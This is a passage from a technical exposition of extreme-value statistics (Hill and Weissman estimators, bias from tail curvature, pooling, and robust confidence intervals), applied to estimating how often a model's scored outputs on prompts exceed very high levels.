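approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation $\gamma$, centred at zero when the bias is negligible. This is also the limit of $\sqrt k(\hat\gamma - \gamma)$, because the threshold's contribution disappears after division by $\log d$.

The condition on $(\log d)/\sqrt k$ limits how far one may extrapolate. Bobbia and colleagues explain it by separating the shape of the error from its size. For the Hill estimate, they give an explicit bound that holds at every sample size. They compare the distribution of $\sqrt k(\hat\gamma - \gamma)$, for a given threshold, with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\gamma$. The distance between them, measured as the smallest average shift that turns one into the other, is at most

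$$\sqrt k\,A_1(t) + \frac{\left(4 + 3\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)\gamma}{\sqrt k}.$$

Here the threshold is the level exceeded with probability $1/t$, and $A_1(t)$ is the average departure, on the log scale, of the tail beyond it from an exact power law. For a Pareto tail, $A_1(t)$ is zero and the bound is about $6.4\gamma/\sqrt k$. With $k = 100$, the bound guarantees only that the distance is below 0.64 standard deviations, and guaranteeing 0.1 would take about 4,100 exceedances. The actual distance is much smaller. Under the gamma distribution, the 2.5 and 97.5 percent points of the Hill estimate are at $-1.86$ and $+2.05$ standard deviations, close to the normal values of $\pm 1.96$.

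For the Weissman estimate, Bobbia and colleagues divide $\log(\hat q/q)$ by $v = (\log d)/\sqrt k$ and show that the ratio is close to normal. They give only the order of magnitude of its distance from normal, which does not depend on $d$, so extrapolating further does not make the approximation worse. But the error $\log(\hat q/q)$ is $v$ times this ratio, so its typical size is $\gamma v$. The estimator is therefore consistent only when $v$ tends to zero as the sample grows, which rules out arbitrarily small $p$.

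Drees (2003), in *Extreme quantile estimation for dependent data, with applications to finance*, calls this mathematical requirement very weak, since it holds whenever $p$ falls no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$ and $k$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. For $n = 5{,}000$, one in a billion is about $n^{-2.4}$, so a sequence of growing samples with $p$ shrinking at that rate would satisfy the theorem.

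A developer with one sample has to look at the value of $v$ instead. With $k = 100$, it is 0.46 for a one-in-5,000 score, 0.99 for one in a million and 1.68 for one in a billion, and the last two are far from zero. Larger samples reduce $v$ slowly. If $p$ stayed at about $n^{-2.4}$ and $k$ at about $n^{0.54}$, as in the running example, $v$ would still be 0.65 with a million prompts.

Choosing a tolerable error and solving for the extrapolation distance is more useful. With 100 exceedances above the top 2 percent, the developer can estimate a probability within a factor of two only down to about 1 in 1,500. Three or four of the 5,000 prompts should exceed the corresponding level anyway. If the developer accepts an error of a factor of ten, the limit is about 1 in 6 million.

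### Confidence intervals

The normal limit leads to two different intervals for the quantile. On the log scale, with the threshold's variance included, the 95 percent interval is

$$\hat q(p)\,\exp\left(\pm 1.96\,\hat\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (\log d)^2}{k}}\right).$$

Bobbia and colleagues use $\log d$ in place of $\sqrt{1 + (\log d)^2}$, which hardly matters at large $d$. The alternative applies the delta method, which approximates a function by a straight line, and puts a symmetric margin around the estimate itself:

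$$\hat q(p)\left(1 \pm 1.96\,\hat\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (\log d)^2}{k}}\right).$$

Drees proves the same limit for the log error and the relative error, so in theory the choice makes no difference. It makes a large difference for the developer:

| Exceedance probability | Estimated level | Log-scale interval | Symmetric interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 63 to 159 | 54 to 146 |
| 1 in a million | 1,414 | 533 to 3,750 | 35 to 2,790 |
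| 1 in a billion | 44,700 | 8,600 to 233,000 | −29,000 to 119,000 |

The one-in-a-billion score cannot be negative or even below 10, the level that one prompt in 50 exceeds. The symmetric interval's upper limit is also about half that of the log-scale interval. The two intervals agree only when the relative error is small, because $\log(1+x)$ is close to $x$ only when $x$ is small. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* recommends the log scale on practical grounds, because it tends to give more accurate intervals, and cites Drees's results in support.

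Even the log-scale interval is slightly too low for an exact Pareto tail, because it ignores the skewness of the Hill estimate. The gamma distribution accounts for this skewness, and under it a Hill estimate of 0.5 with $k = 100$ is compatible with tail indices from 0.415 to 0.615. With the threshold held at 10, the interval for the one-in-a-billion score then runs from about 10,700 to 307,000. The normal approximation puts the upper limit about a quarter too low, which matters most to a developer concerned with how high the score could be.

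For the probability of exceeding a fixed score, the log-scale interval is

$$\hat p(x)\,\exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1 + (\log \hat d)^2}{k}}\right), \qquad \hat d = \frac{k}{n\hat p(x)}.$$

For a score of 1,000, the estimate was 2 in a million, so $\hat d$ is 10,000 and the factor is 6.1. The interval runs from about 0.3 to 12 in a million.

All these intervals assume that the developer fixed $k$ in advance and that the prompts are independent. Trying several values of $k$ and keeping a convenient one adds uncertainty that the formulas leave out. Dependence can do more harm, because high values in a time series often come in clusters, and a cluster carries less information about the tail than the same number of independent observations. Drees warns that an upper confidence bound that assumes independence will then often greatly understate the risk. His limit theorem replaces $\gamma^2$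 with a variance that accounts for how often high values occur close together, and he provides estimators of that variance.

Suppose each prompt in the sample of 5,000 appeared four times in nearly identical form. The 100 exceedances would then contain only about 25 independent scores, but the extrapolation ratio would not change. The standard error would double, which would square the error factor. For the one-in-a-billion probability, the factor would rise from 27 to about 740, while the usual formula would still give 27.

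### Corrections to the variance

A limit theorem keeps only the largest source of error and drops terms that become negligible in very large samples, but those terms may still matter at $k = 100$. Daouia and colleagues studied this problem for extreme expectiles, which are risk measures based on an asymmetric squared loss and so depend on the size of tail losses as well as their frequency. They trace the inaccuracy of the usual intervals to approximations in the relation between expectiles and quantiles, neglected correlations between estimates, and the delta method.

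One of their estimators multiplies the Weissman quantile by $(1/\hat\gamma - 1)^{-\hat\gamma}$, for tails with $\gamma$ below 1. The multiplier depends on the Hill estimate, so the slope error enters a second time. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$m(\gamma) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \log\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\right),$$

and the slope error is now multiplied by $\log d + m(\gamma)$ instead of $\log d$. The limit theorem ignores $m(\gamma)$ because it stays fixed while $\log d$ grows. In their simulations with 1,000 observations and a target level of 1 in 1,000, $\log d$ is only 3.9 at $k = 50$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $m(\gamma)$ is 2 and the slope's contribution to the standard error is about 50 percent larger than the limit theorem implies. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it is 2.6 times as large. At the developer's distance of $\log d = 16.8$, the increase for $\gamma = 0.5$ would be only 12 percent.

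Daouia and colleagues restore the missing terms, including the threshold's noise and its correlation with the other estimates. They also replace the delta method's linear approximation with a longer expansion, up to terms of order $1/k^2$. The correction can widen the interval, but it narrows it when $\gamma$ is below about 0.218, because $m(\gamma)$ is then negative.

The logarithm of the Weissman quantile is linear in the Hill estimate, so the delta method introduces no error on the log scale, and the only correction is the 1 in $1 + (\log d)^2$. The tail probability needs slightly more correction because it depends on $1/\hat\gamma$. For an exact Pareto tail, the standard deviation of $\gamma/\hat\gamma$ exceeds $1/\sqrt k$ by 2 percent at $k = 100$ and by 9 percent at $k = 25$.

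Resampling the data is not a reliable way to avoid such algebra. Daouia and colleagues point to earlier proofs that the ordinary bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed data, fails for the largest observation and for the mean of heavy-tailed data. Bootstrapping smaller subsamples has performed poorly for the tail index. Hall and Weissman (1997), in *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities*, proposed a nonstandard bootstrap for a different purpose, to measure how accurate the Pareto approximation is and construct the estimator accordingly.

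### Pooling samples with the same tail index

Since most of the error comes from the slope, a developer can reduce it by borrowing exceedances from other samples. Suppose four products each have 5,000 scored prompts and $k = 100$, and their scores share a tail index but not a threshold. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the four Hill estimates,

$$\hat\gamma_{\text{pool}} = \sum_j w_j\hat\gamma_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

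For independent samples, weights proportional to the numbers of exceedances $k_j$ minimize the variance of the pooled slope. Its standard error is then $\gamma/\sqrt{400}$, half that of a single sample. Each product keeps its own threshold and uses the pooled slope in the Weissman formula. Pooling doesn't reduce the threshold's variance, but that variance is too small to matter. At $d = 20$ million, the 95 percent factor for the probability falls from 27 to about 5.3, and the factor for the quantile falls from 5.2 to 2.3.

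Companies could do this without exchanging any prompts, since each needs to share only its Hill estimate and its $k_j$. *Optimal pooling* shows that if one data set is split among several machines, pooling their estimates with the best weights is, in the limit, as precise as a Hill estimate from the combined data. Any improvement from pooling therefore comes from the additional data, not from the splitting.

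Pooling helps less when high values occur together. If the developer gives the same prompts to two models, many of the prompts that score high on one may score high on the other. With equal $k$ and equal weights, the variance of the pooled slope is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{1 + R}{2},$$

where $R$ is the limiting share of one model's exceedances that are also exceedances for the other. With $R = 0.5$ and 100 exceedances from each model, the pooled slope is only as precise as one from 133 independent exceedances. With $R = 1$, the additional model contributes nothing.

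The larger risk is that the tail indices differ. *Optimal pooling* provides a test, which for independent samples compares

$$\Lambda = \sum_j k_j\,\frac{(\hat\gamma_j - \hat\gamma_{\text{pool}})^2}{\hat\gamma_j^2}$$

with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of samples. The pooled slope here uses weights proportional to $k_j/\hat\gamma_j^2$. For two samples with $k = 100$ and Hill estimates of 0.4 and 0.6, $\Lambda$ is 7.7, well above the 5 percent critical value of 3.84, and the developer should not pool. With estimates of 0.45 and 0.55, $\Lambda$ is 2.0 and the test does not reject equality. Yet if those two estimates were the true tail indices and the thresholds were the same, the one-in-a-billion scores would differ by a factor of 5.4.

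## Theory: bias when the tail is only approximately a power law

The error factors for an exact Pareto tail account only for sampling noise. For most real tails, the log-log plot of level against return period is slightly curved, but the Weissman estimator extrapolates along a straight line with a slope measured near the threshold. This causes a bias that depends on how much curvature remains at the threshold and how quickly it decreases farther into the tail.

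### The second-order condition

Let $U(t) = q(1/t)$ be the level with return period $t$. Under an exact power law, $\log U(ty) - \log U(t)$ equals $\gamma\log y$. The second-order condition describes what is left over when the law is only approximate. It requires a function $A(t)$, which tends to zero and keeps the same sign for large $t$, and a number $\rho < 0$ such that, for every $y > 0$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\log U(ty) - \log U(t) - \gamma\log y}{A(t)} = \frac{y^{\rho}-1}{\rho}.$$

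*On the Estimation of the Second Order Parameter for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deme, Gardes and Girard, 2013) uses this logarithmic form. Under this form, the departure from a power law beyond the level $U(t)$ has size $A(t)$ and a fixed shape that depends only on $\rho$.

For a smooth tail, the slope of the log-log curve at return period $t$ is approximately $\gamma + A(t)$. The threshold has return period $n/k$, so the slope there differs from its limit $\gamma$ by about $A(n/k)$. $A(t)$ shrinks roughly like $t^\rho$. If the threshold becomes ten times rarer, $A$ falls by a factor of about 10 when $\rho = -1$, 3.2 when $\rho = -0.5$ and only 1.26 when $\rho = -0.1$.

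Allouche and colleagues list the values of $\rho$ for common distributions. The Fréchet distribution has $\rho = -1$, Student's t has $\rho = -2\gamma$ and the generalized Pareto has $\rho = -\gamma$. In the last two families, tails with a smaller tail index $\gamma$ therefore approach a power law more slowly.

### Two biases with opposite signs

The first bias comes from the slope. The Hill estimate is the average of the first $k$ scaled gaps $E_i$ between neighbouring log scores. Each gap measures the slope of the curve near return period $n/i$, so its mean is about

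$$\gamma + A(n/i) \approx \gamma + A(n/k)\left(\frac{i}{k}\right)^{-\rho}.$$

The average of $(i/k)^{-\rho}$ over the $k$ gaps is close to $\int_0^1 u^{-\rho}\,du = 1/(1-\rho)$. The Hill estimate therefore has a bias of $A(n/k)/(1-\rho)$, which the Weissman formula multiplies by $\log d$.

The second bias would remain even if the developer knew $\gamma$. Setting $t = n/k$ and $y = d$ in the second-order condition shows that the true log quantile lies above the log threshold by about

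$$\gamma\log d + A(n/k)\,\frac{d^\rho-1}{\rho}.$$

The Weissman formula has no counterpart to the last term, so the estimate falls short by that amount. The total bias of the log quantile is

$$A(n/k)\left[\frac{\log d}{1-\rho} - \frac{d^\rho-1}{\rho}\right].$$

The two parts of the bias partly cancel because they come from the same curvature. Suppose $A$ is positive, so the curve is steepest at the threshold and flattens further out. The Hill estimate is then too high, which raises the quantile estimate. But because the true curve starts out steeper than $\gamma$, it rises above a line drawn from the threshold with slope $\gamma$, and extrapolating along that line would underestimate the quantile.

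Since $d^\rho$ tends to zero, the extra height never exceeds $A(n/k)/|\rho|$, while the slope bias grows indefinitely with $\log d$. With $\rho = -0.5$, the two are equal at $d \approx 5.7$, and beyond that the slope bias is larger. The usual limit theorem for the Weissman estimate includes only the slope bias, because the extra height tends to zero after division by $\log d$.

When $A$ is negative, all the signs reverse and the estimates of distant quantiles are too low. Gösgens and colleagues point out that if $\sqrt k\,|A(n/k)|$ is also large, the Hill estimate will almost certainly make the tail look too light.

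### A Burr example

The Burr distribution has exceedance probability $(1+x^\zeta)^{-\theta}$, with $\gamma = 1/(\zeta\theta)$ and $\rho = -1/\theta$. Taking $\theta = 2$ and $\zeta = 1$ gives $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.5$, and the quantile function is simply

$$U(t) = \sqrt t - 1.$$

The slope of $\log U$ against $\log t$ is $0.5/(1 - t^{-1/2})$, or about $0.5 + 0.5\,t^{-1/2}$, so $A(t) \approx 0.5\,t^{-1/2}$. With 5,000 prompts and $k = 100$, the threshold has a return period of 50, so $A(50) \approx 0.071$. The Hill bias is about $0.071/1.5 = 0.047$, or 9 percent of the true tail index of 0.5.

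For the one-in-a-billion score, $\log d$ is 16.8 and the slope bias adds 0.79 to the log quantile. The missing height subtracts 0.14, leaving a net bias of 0.65, so the estimate is 1.9 times the true value.

The exact quantile function provides a check. The last column below uses the threshold's true level, 6.07, and the Hill estimate's exact mean, 0.553.

| Exceedance probability | Slope bias × log d | Missing height | Net bias | Factor, first-order | Factor, exact |
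|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.217 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 1 in a million | 0.467 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.792 | 0.141 | 0.651 | 1.92 | 2.09 |

The true one-in-a-billion score is 31,622, but the estimate is about 65,900. The same bias makes the estimated probability of a score above 31,622 about 3.8 times too large. Within the range of the data, the bias is at most 11 percent, far less than the noise, so a developer who checked the fitted line against the sample would see nothing wrong.

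The first-order formula gives 1.92 instead of 2.09 because it leaves out the higher powers of $t^\rho$. At the threshold, $50^{-0.5}$ is 0.14 and its square is only 0.02, but that is enough to raise the Hill bias from 9.4 to 10.6 percent of the tail index. Extrapolation then multiplies that difference by 16.8.

The first-order formula becomes much less reliable when convergence is slower. For a Burr distribution with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.25$, the formula implies that the one-in-a-billion estimate is 6 times too large, but the exact factor is 16. With $\rho = -1$, the formula and the exact calculation both give a factor of 1.08.

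This Burr variable is an exact Pareto variable minus 1, so the example also shows how the Hill estimate's dependence on the zero point affects the estimate of an extreme quantile. Suppose a developer's scores follow an exact Pareto distribution with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a smallest value of 1. The true one-in-a-billion score is 31,623, and shifting every score by 1 moves it by only 1. But subtracting 1 from every score doubles the typical estimate, while adding 1 makes $A$ negative and lowers the estimate to 0.56 times the true value.

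### Bias and sample size

With 100 exceedances, the bias in this example is slightly smaller than the standard error of the log quantile, which is 0.84, so an interval based on the sampling-error formula would still usually contain the true score. If the developer collects 500,000 prompts and keeps the threshold at the top 2 percent, the 10,000 exceedances reduce the standard error to a tenth of that, but the bias stays the same. A typical 95 percent interval would then run from about 55,000 to 79,000, well above the true score of 31,622.

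The developer therefore has to raise the threshold as the sample grows. The best $k$ for estimating the slope minimizes the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. In the Burr example, this gives $k = 1.5\sqrt n$, or 106 for 5,000 prompts, so $k = 100$ was already close to the best choice. At the optimum, the bias is as large as the standard error, so a confidence interval that ignores the bias will be off-centre.

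*Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* gives $n^{2\rho/(1-2\rho)}$ as the rate at which the smallest possible mean squared error falls. Halving the typical error of the slope takes four times as many prompts for an exact Pareto tail, 16 times as many when $\rho = -0.5$, and 64 times as many when $\rho = -0.25$.

### When the extrapolation error alone vanishes

If the developer knew the threshold quantile and the tail index exactly, then under the second-order condition with $\rho < 0$ the only remaining error would be the missing height, which is at most $|A(n/k)/\rho|$ in the log quantile. This error therefore vanishes as the threshold rises, however far the developer extrapolates. In the Burr example, with the threshold at the top 2 percent, a line with the correct slope puts the one-in-a-billion score 14 percent too low, and the error is hardly any larger at one in a trillion.

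If $\rho$ is zero, $(d^\rho - 1)/\rho$ becomes $\log d$, and the missing height no longer approaches a limit as $d$ grows. For the bias to vanish, the departure $A(n/k)$ must then shrink faster than $\log d$ grows. A developer cannot tell from a finite sample whether $\rho$ is zero or slightly below it, and so cannot rely on the limit to keep the error small at a given threshold.

Albert, Dutfoy and Girard (2020), in *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error*, study the relative extrapolation error separately from estimation noise. They show that this error can be interpreted as the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for it to tend to zero as the sample grows. On the log-log graph, the expansion is a straight line and the remainder is the curve's departure from that line.

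Albert, Dutfoy and Girard compare the Weissman estimator with the Exponential Tail estimator, which is designed for the Gumbel class of distributions, whose tails are lighter than any power law. The conditions for the Exponential Tail estimator divide the Gumbel class into three groups, while the Weissman error behaves the same way for all power-law tails. The approximations in *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* also show that the Weissman estimator can have the smaller extrapolation error in parts of the Gumbel class.

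Most of the bias at one in a billion comes from measuring the slope too close to the middle of the distribution. Extrapolating along a straight line adds only limited bias when the slope is right.

### The refined Weissman estimator

Allouche and colleagues use this fact to cancel the bias. They keep $k$ observations above the threshold but estimate the slope from a smaller number, $k^*$. The slope then comes from further out, where the curve is flatter, and its bias falls to

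$$\frac{A(n/k^*)}{1-\rho} \approx \frac{A(n/k)}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{k^*}{k}\right)^{-\rho}.$$

Multiplying by $\log d$ and setting the result equal to the missing height removes $A$ from the equation. The solution is

$$k^* = k\left(\frac{-\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log d}{1-d^\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The refined estimate is $X_{(k+1)}\,d^{\hat\gamma}$, with $\hat\gamma$ computed from the top $k^*$ observations. $k^*$ is chosen so that the bias left in $\hat\gamma$ offsets the error from extrapolating as if the tail were an exact power law. This requires a value for $\rho$ but not for the size or sign of $A$. The cancellation relies on $A(t)$ being close to a constant times $t^\rho$, which holds for the Burr, Student and Fréchet distributions.

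As $d$ grows, $k^*$ becomes a smaller fraction of $k$. For the one-in-a-billion score with $k = 100$ and $\rho = -1$, the bracket is 8.4, and multiplying $k$ by its reciprocal gives a $k^*$ of about 12 observations. With $\rho = -0.5$ the bracket is 5.6, but it is raised to the power $-2$, so $k^*$ is only about 3.

With only $k^*$ observations for the slope, the standard error of the log quantile becomes

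$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{(\log d)^2}{k^*}}.$$

The table applies this formula to the one-in-a-billion score with $k = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Estimator | Observations for the slope | Standard error of the log quantile | 95% factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Weissman | 100 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| Refined, ρ = −2 | 30 | 1.54 | 20 |
| Refined, ρ = −1 | 12 | 2.43 | 116 |
| Refined, ρ = −0.5 | 3 | 4.85 | 13,500 |

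The normal approximation is poor with three observations, so 13,500 only indicates the scale of the problem. In the Burr example, the refined estimator would remove a twofold bias but add noise of a factor of thousands. With $\rho = -0.25$, the formula gives 0.7 observations, so the estimate does not exist.

The developer could start from a much larger $k$. Allouche and colleagues let $k$ run up to $n-1$, because $k^*$ stays far smaller. With $k = 2{,}500$, the threshold is the median and the slope uses 56 observations when $\rho = -0.5$. The 95 percent factor falls to about 14. But the first-order formula is inaccurate so far into the middle of the distribution, and on the exact Burr quantiles the estimate is now 37 percent too low. The plain estimator with $k = 100$ has a larger bias but a smaller overall error.

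The trade-off is better for less extreme targets, such as the levels with probabilities of $1/n$ and $1/(2n)$ on which Allouche and colleagues tested the estimator. For the one-in-5,000 score with $k = 100$ and $\rho = -0.5$, the slope estimate uses 34 observations, and the 95 percent factor rises only from 1.6 to 2.2.

### Correcting the slope and the curve

A different approach keeps all $k$ observations and subtracts an estimate of the bias. For many distributions $A(t)$ is approximately $\beta\gamma t^\rho$, where $\beta$ is a constant. The corrected Hill estimate is

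$$\hat\gamma_c = \hat\gamma\left(1 - \frac{\hat\beta}{1-\hat\rho}\left(\frac nk\right)^{\hat\rho}\right).$$

In the Burr example, where $\beta$ is 1, correcting with the true values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ reduces the typical Hill estimate from 0.553 to 0.501. Using the corrected slope in the ordinary Weissman formula gives a one-in-a-billion score 13 percent too low, because the correction removes the slope bias but doesn't restore the missing height.

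Gomes and Pestana's corrected Weissman estimator, as Allouche and colleagues present it, adds the height as well:

$$X_{(k+1)}\left[d\,\exp\left(\hat\beta\left(\frac nk\right)^{\hat\rho}\frac{d^{\hat\rho}-1}{\hat\rho}\right)\right]^{\hat\gamma_c}.$$

With the true $\beta$ and $\rho$, this comes within 0.1 percent of the true level in the Burr example. Correcting only the Hill estimate can therefore turn an overestimate of the quantile into an underestimate.

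These corrections can add much less variance than reducing $k$ does. *Reducing bias and MSE in estimation of heavy tails* (Maribe, Verster and Beirlant, 2016) describes a class of corrected estimators, introduced by Caeiro and colleagues in 2005, that reduces the bias without increasing the variance above that of the Hill estimate. This requires an adequate external estimate of the two second-order parameters, meaning one that does not come from the same $k$ observations. Maribe and colleagues treat the same problem with Bayesian methods.

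El Methni and Girard (2026), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of reduced-bias extreme risk measures from heavy-tailed distributions*, build the curvature into the model from the start. Their refined Pareto distribution has the quantile function

$$\frac{U(y)}{U(1)} = y^\gamma\exp\left(\beta\gamma\,\frac{y^\rho-1}{\rho}\right), \qquad y \ge 1,$$

where $U(1)$ is the smallest possible value. The slope on the log-log graph is $\gamma(1+\beta y^\rho)$, which starts at $\gamma(1+\beta)$ and settles at $\gamma$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary Pareto distribution.

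Raising the threshold to the level exceeded with probability $k/n$ leaves $\gamma$ and $\rho$ unchanged and multiplies $\beta$ by $(n/k)^\rho$, so the same family can describe the tail above any threshold. With the correct parameters for the top 2 percent, it reproduces the Burr example's one-in-a-billion score to within about 1 percent.

El Methni and Girard fit the three parameters using approximate Bayesian computation. In general, this method draws many candidate parameters from a prior distribution, simulates data from each, and keeps the candidates whose simulated data resemble the real sample. Each retained candidate implies an extreme quantile, and the spread of these quantiles gives a credible interval. Unlike a correction with fixed $\beta$ and $\rho$, this interval can reflect uncertainty about the curvature. With few exceedances, however, the prior will strongly influence the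 estimate of that uncertainty.

*Supplementary material for 'Approximate Bayesian Computation of reduced-bias extreme risk measures'* contains a proof that the error in the slope still dominates as $d$ grows. The proof keeps the estimate of $\rho$ below a fixed negative bound, because if the estimate were near zero, the curvature term could grow with $\log d$, as the slope error does.

The generalized Pareto distribution can also account for some curvature, through its separate scale parameter. It fits the Burr example exactly, because that distribution belongs to the family. But its tail index estimate is less precise. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* gives a standard error of about $(1+\gamma)/\sqrt k$, three times that of the Hill estimate at $\gamma = 0.5$. With 100 exceedances, the 95 percent factor for the one-in-a-billion score is roughly 65, after allowing for the correlation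 between the scale and tail index estimates. The factor for the Hill estimate is 5.2, plus a bias of a factor of two.

### Choosing k by the fit to the quantiles

Most formal methods for choosing $k$ minimize an estimate of the mean squared error of the tail index. Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries (2024), in *Tail Index Estimation*, argue that these methods often perform poorly in finite samples, even though they are consistent in the limit. They choose $k$ by how well the Weissman formula reproduces the large observations already in the sample. For each $k$ they compute

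$$\max_{1\le j\le T}\left|X_{(j+1)} - X_{(k)}\left(\frac kj\right)^{\hat\gamma}\right|,$$

and keep the $k$ for which this largest gap is smallest. The second term is the Weissman estimate of the level exceeded with probability $j/n$, and $T$ sets how far down the sample the comparison goes.

Danielsson and colleagues measure the gap in units of the score because a small error in a tail probability corresponds to a large error in the quantile. This choice gives the most weight to the highest observations. In the running example, the fitted line has a height of 100 at the largest score and 14.1 at the 50th largest, so a 20 percent discrepancy counts as 20 points at the first and 2.8 at the second. Taking the maximum gap instead of the average also keeps the many moderate scores from diluting the result, so the choice of $T$ matters little. When $\gamma$ is above 1, they recommend measuring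 the gap in probabilities instead.

The weight on the highest scores is also a weakness, because they are the noisiest. If the true tail is the fitted Pareto line, the largest of 5,000 scores lies between 52 and 630 in 95 percent of samples. One unusually high score can therefore decide which $k$ has the smallest gap. Danielsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of the method's consistency in estimating the tail index, and they rely on simulations to support it.

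Like any check of fit, the criterion also applies only within the range of the data, so it would miss most of the bias at a probability of one in a billion in the Burr example.

### Why ρ is hard to estimate

The refined Weissman estimator and the bias corrections all depend on $\rho$, which describes how the slope changes along the curve. Estimating $\rho$ requires detecting small differences in the average size of the scaled gaps, and each scaled gap has a standard deviation about as large as its mean.

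For the estimators that Deme and colleagues study, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k\,A(n/k)}.$$

It tends to zero only if $\sqrt k\,A(n/k)$ grows without limit. To estimate the tail index, however, an analyst wants $\sqrt k\,A(n/k)$ to stay small, because it measures the Hill estimator's bias relative to its standard error. A value of $k$ that suits the tail index is therefore too small for estimating $\rho$.

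The Burr example shows how much too small. Treat the scaled gaps as independent exponential variables with means $\gamma + A(n/k)(i/k)^{-\rho}$, and suppose that $\gamma$, $A(n/k)$ and $\rho$ are all unknown. For $\rho = -0.5$ and small $A$, the Fisher information gives a smallest attainable standard error for $\rho$ of about

$$\frac{8.5\,\gamma}{\sqrt k\,A(n/k)}.$$

With 5,000 prompts, the standard error of the estimate of $\rho$ is $600/k$. At $k = 100$ it is 6, while the true value of $\rho$ is $-0.5$. At $k = 1{,}000$ it is still 0.6, and the threshold is at the top 20 percent of scores, where the first-order description of the curve is already poor. If the threshold stayed at the top 2 percent, estimating $\rho$ with a standard error of 0.1 would take 360,000 exceedances, or 18 million prompts.

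Software makes the estimate of $\rho$ much less noisy by using almost the whole sample. The default that Allouche and colleagues adopt uses the top $n^{0.999}$ observations, which is 4,958 of the 5,000 prompts. As a result, ordinary prompts largely determine a parameter that is supposed to describe the tail.

Fixing $\rho$ at $-1$ is a common alternative, and Deme and colleagues note that it can still reduce the bias. Suppose the developer does this in the Burr example, where the true $\rho$ is $-0.5$, and knows the relative departure at the threshold, $\beta(n/k)^\rho = 0.14$. The corrected Weissman estimate is then 16 percent too high, compared with 109 percent without correction. In practice the developer would have to use the same few thousand scores to estimate the departure too.

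## Theory: what the sample cannot rule out, and estimates built to err on the safe side

The bias corrections assume that a tail keeps curving beyond the sample the way it curves among the observed scores. Regular variation doesn't require this. It restricts only the tail's limiting behavior, so a tail can follow one power law as far as a given sample reaches and a different one further out.

### Two tails, one sample

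Gösgens and colleagues give a construction that works for any distribution. Let $U(t)$ be the level with return period $t$. Choose a return period $t_0$, keep every level below it, and continue from there with a power law of any tail index $\gamma'$:

$$U_{t_0}(t) = \begin{cases} U(t) & t < t_0,\\ U(t_0)\,(t/t_0)^{\gamma'} & t \ge t_0.\end{cases}$$

An observation falls beyond the change with probability $1/t_0$, so a sample of $n$ contains at least one such observation with probability at most $n/t_0$. If the same random numbers generate a sample from each distribution, the two samples are identical unless they contain such an observation.

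In the running example, a score of 1,000 has a return period of 500,000 on the fitted line, so 99 percent of samples of 5,000 prompts contain no score above it. If the tail index rises from 0.5 to 1 beyond that score, the true one-in-a-billion score is 2 million instead of the estimated 44,700. If it falls to 0.25, the true score is about 6,700.

| Return period where the tail changes | Chance that 5,000 prompts miss it | One-in-a-billion score, tail index 0.25 beyond | One-in-a-billion score, tail index 1 beyond |
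|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90% | 3,800 | 6.3 million |
| 500,000 | 99% | 6,700 | 2 million |
| 5 million | 99.9% | 11,900 | 632,000 |

Only one prompt in 500,000 scores beyond the change, but a billion prompts include about 2,000 of these, and they determine the one-in-a-billion score. The developer would need 1.5 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such score, and about 50 million to get 100 of them and measure the new slope.

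### Why no confidence interval covers this

The log-scale interval for the one-in-a-billion score ran from 8,600 to 233,000, which excludes both 6,700 and 2 million. In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) distinguish uncertainty about the model itself from uncertainty about its parameters, and confidence intervals measure only the latter.

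The limit theorems behind the interval hold for the bent tail, but they describe what happens as the sample grows while the distribution stays fixed. The sample then eventually passes $t_0$ and the Hill estimate moves towards 1, which implies nothing about a sample of 5,000.

No other way of constructing the interval would solve this problem. Suppose some method's interval contained the true one-in-a-billion score in 95 percent of samples for every power-law tail. When the tail bends at 500,000 and the true score is 2 million, the upper limit must be at least 2 million in 95 percent of samples. Samples from the straight tail are identical to those from the bent tail 99 percent of the time, so the upper limit must also reach 2 million in at least 94 percent of samples from the straight tail. The same argument works for any $\gamma'$, however large, so the upper limit would have to be infinite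 in at least 94 percent of samples from the straight tail.

An informative interval therefore requires an assumption about how far the tail may depart from a power law. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, put a cap on this departure and consider every tail that respects it. They prove that an interval with the stated coverage for all those tails cannot be shorter, up to a constant factor, than the worst bias the cap allows. Their own interval for the tail index adds that bias to the usual margin:

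$$\hat\gamma \pm \frac{q\,\hat\gamma + B}{\sqrt k}.$$

Here $B/\sqrt k$ is the largest bias allowed. For a 95 percent interval, the multiplier $q$ is the usual 1.96 if the analyst fixed $k$ in advance. It rises to 2.54 if the analyst may pick any $k$ between half the maximum and the maximum, and to 2.85 if the range starts at a tenth of the maximum.

The cap cannot be determined from the data, so Sasaki and Wang suggest a rule of thumb that allows a bias of up to 10 percent of the tail index. With $k = 100$ and a Hill estimate of 0.5, the interval for the tail index widens from 0.40–0.60 to 0.35–0.65. Putting these limits into the Weissman formula gives a one-in-a-billion score between about 3,700 and 540,000. This range still excludes 2 million, because the bias from the bent tail exceeds the assumed cap. The Hill bias in the Burr example, 10.6 percent, also slightly exceeds it.

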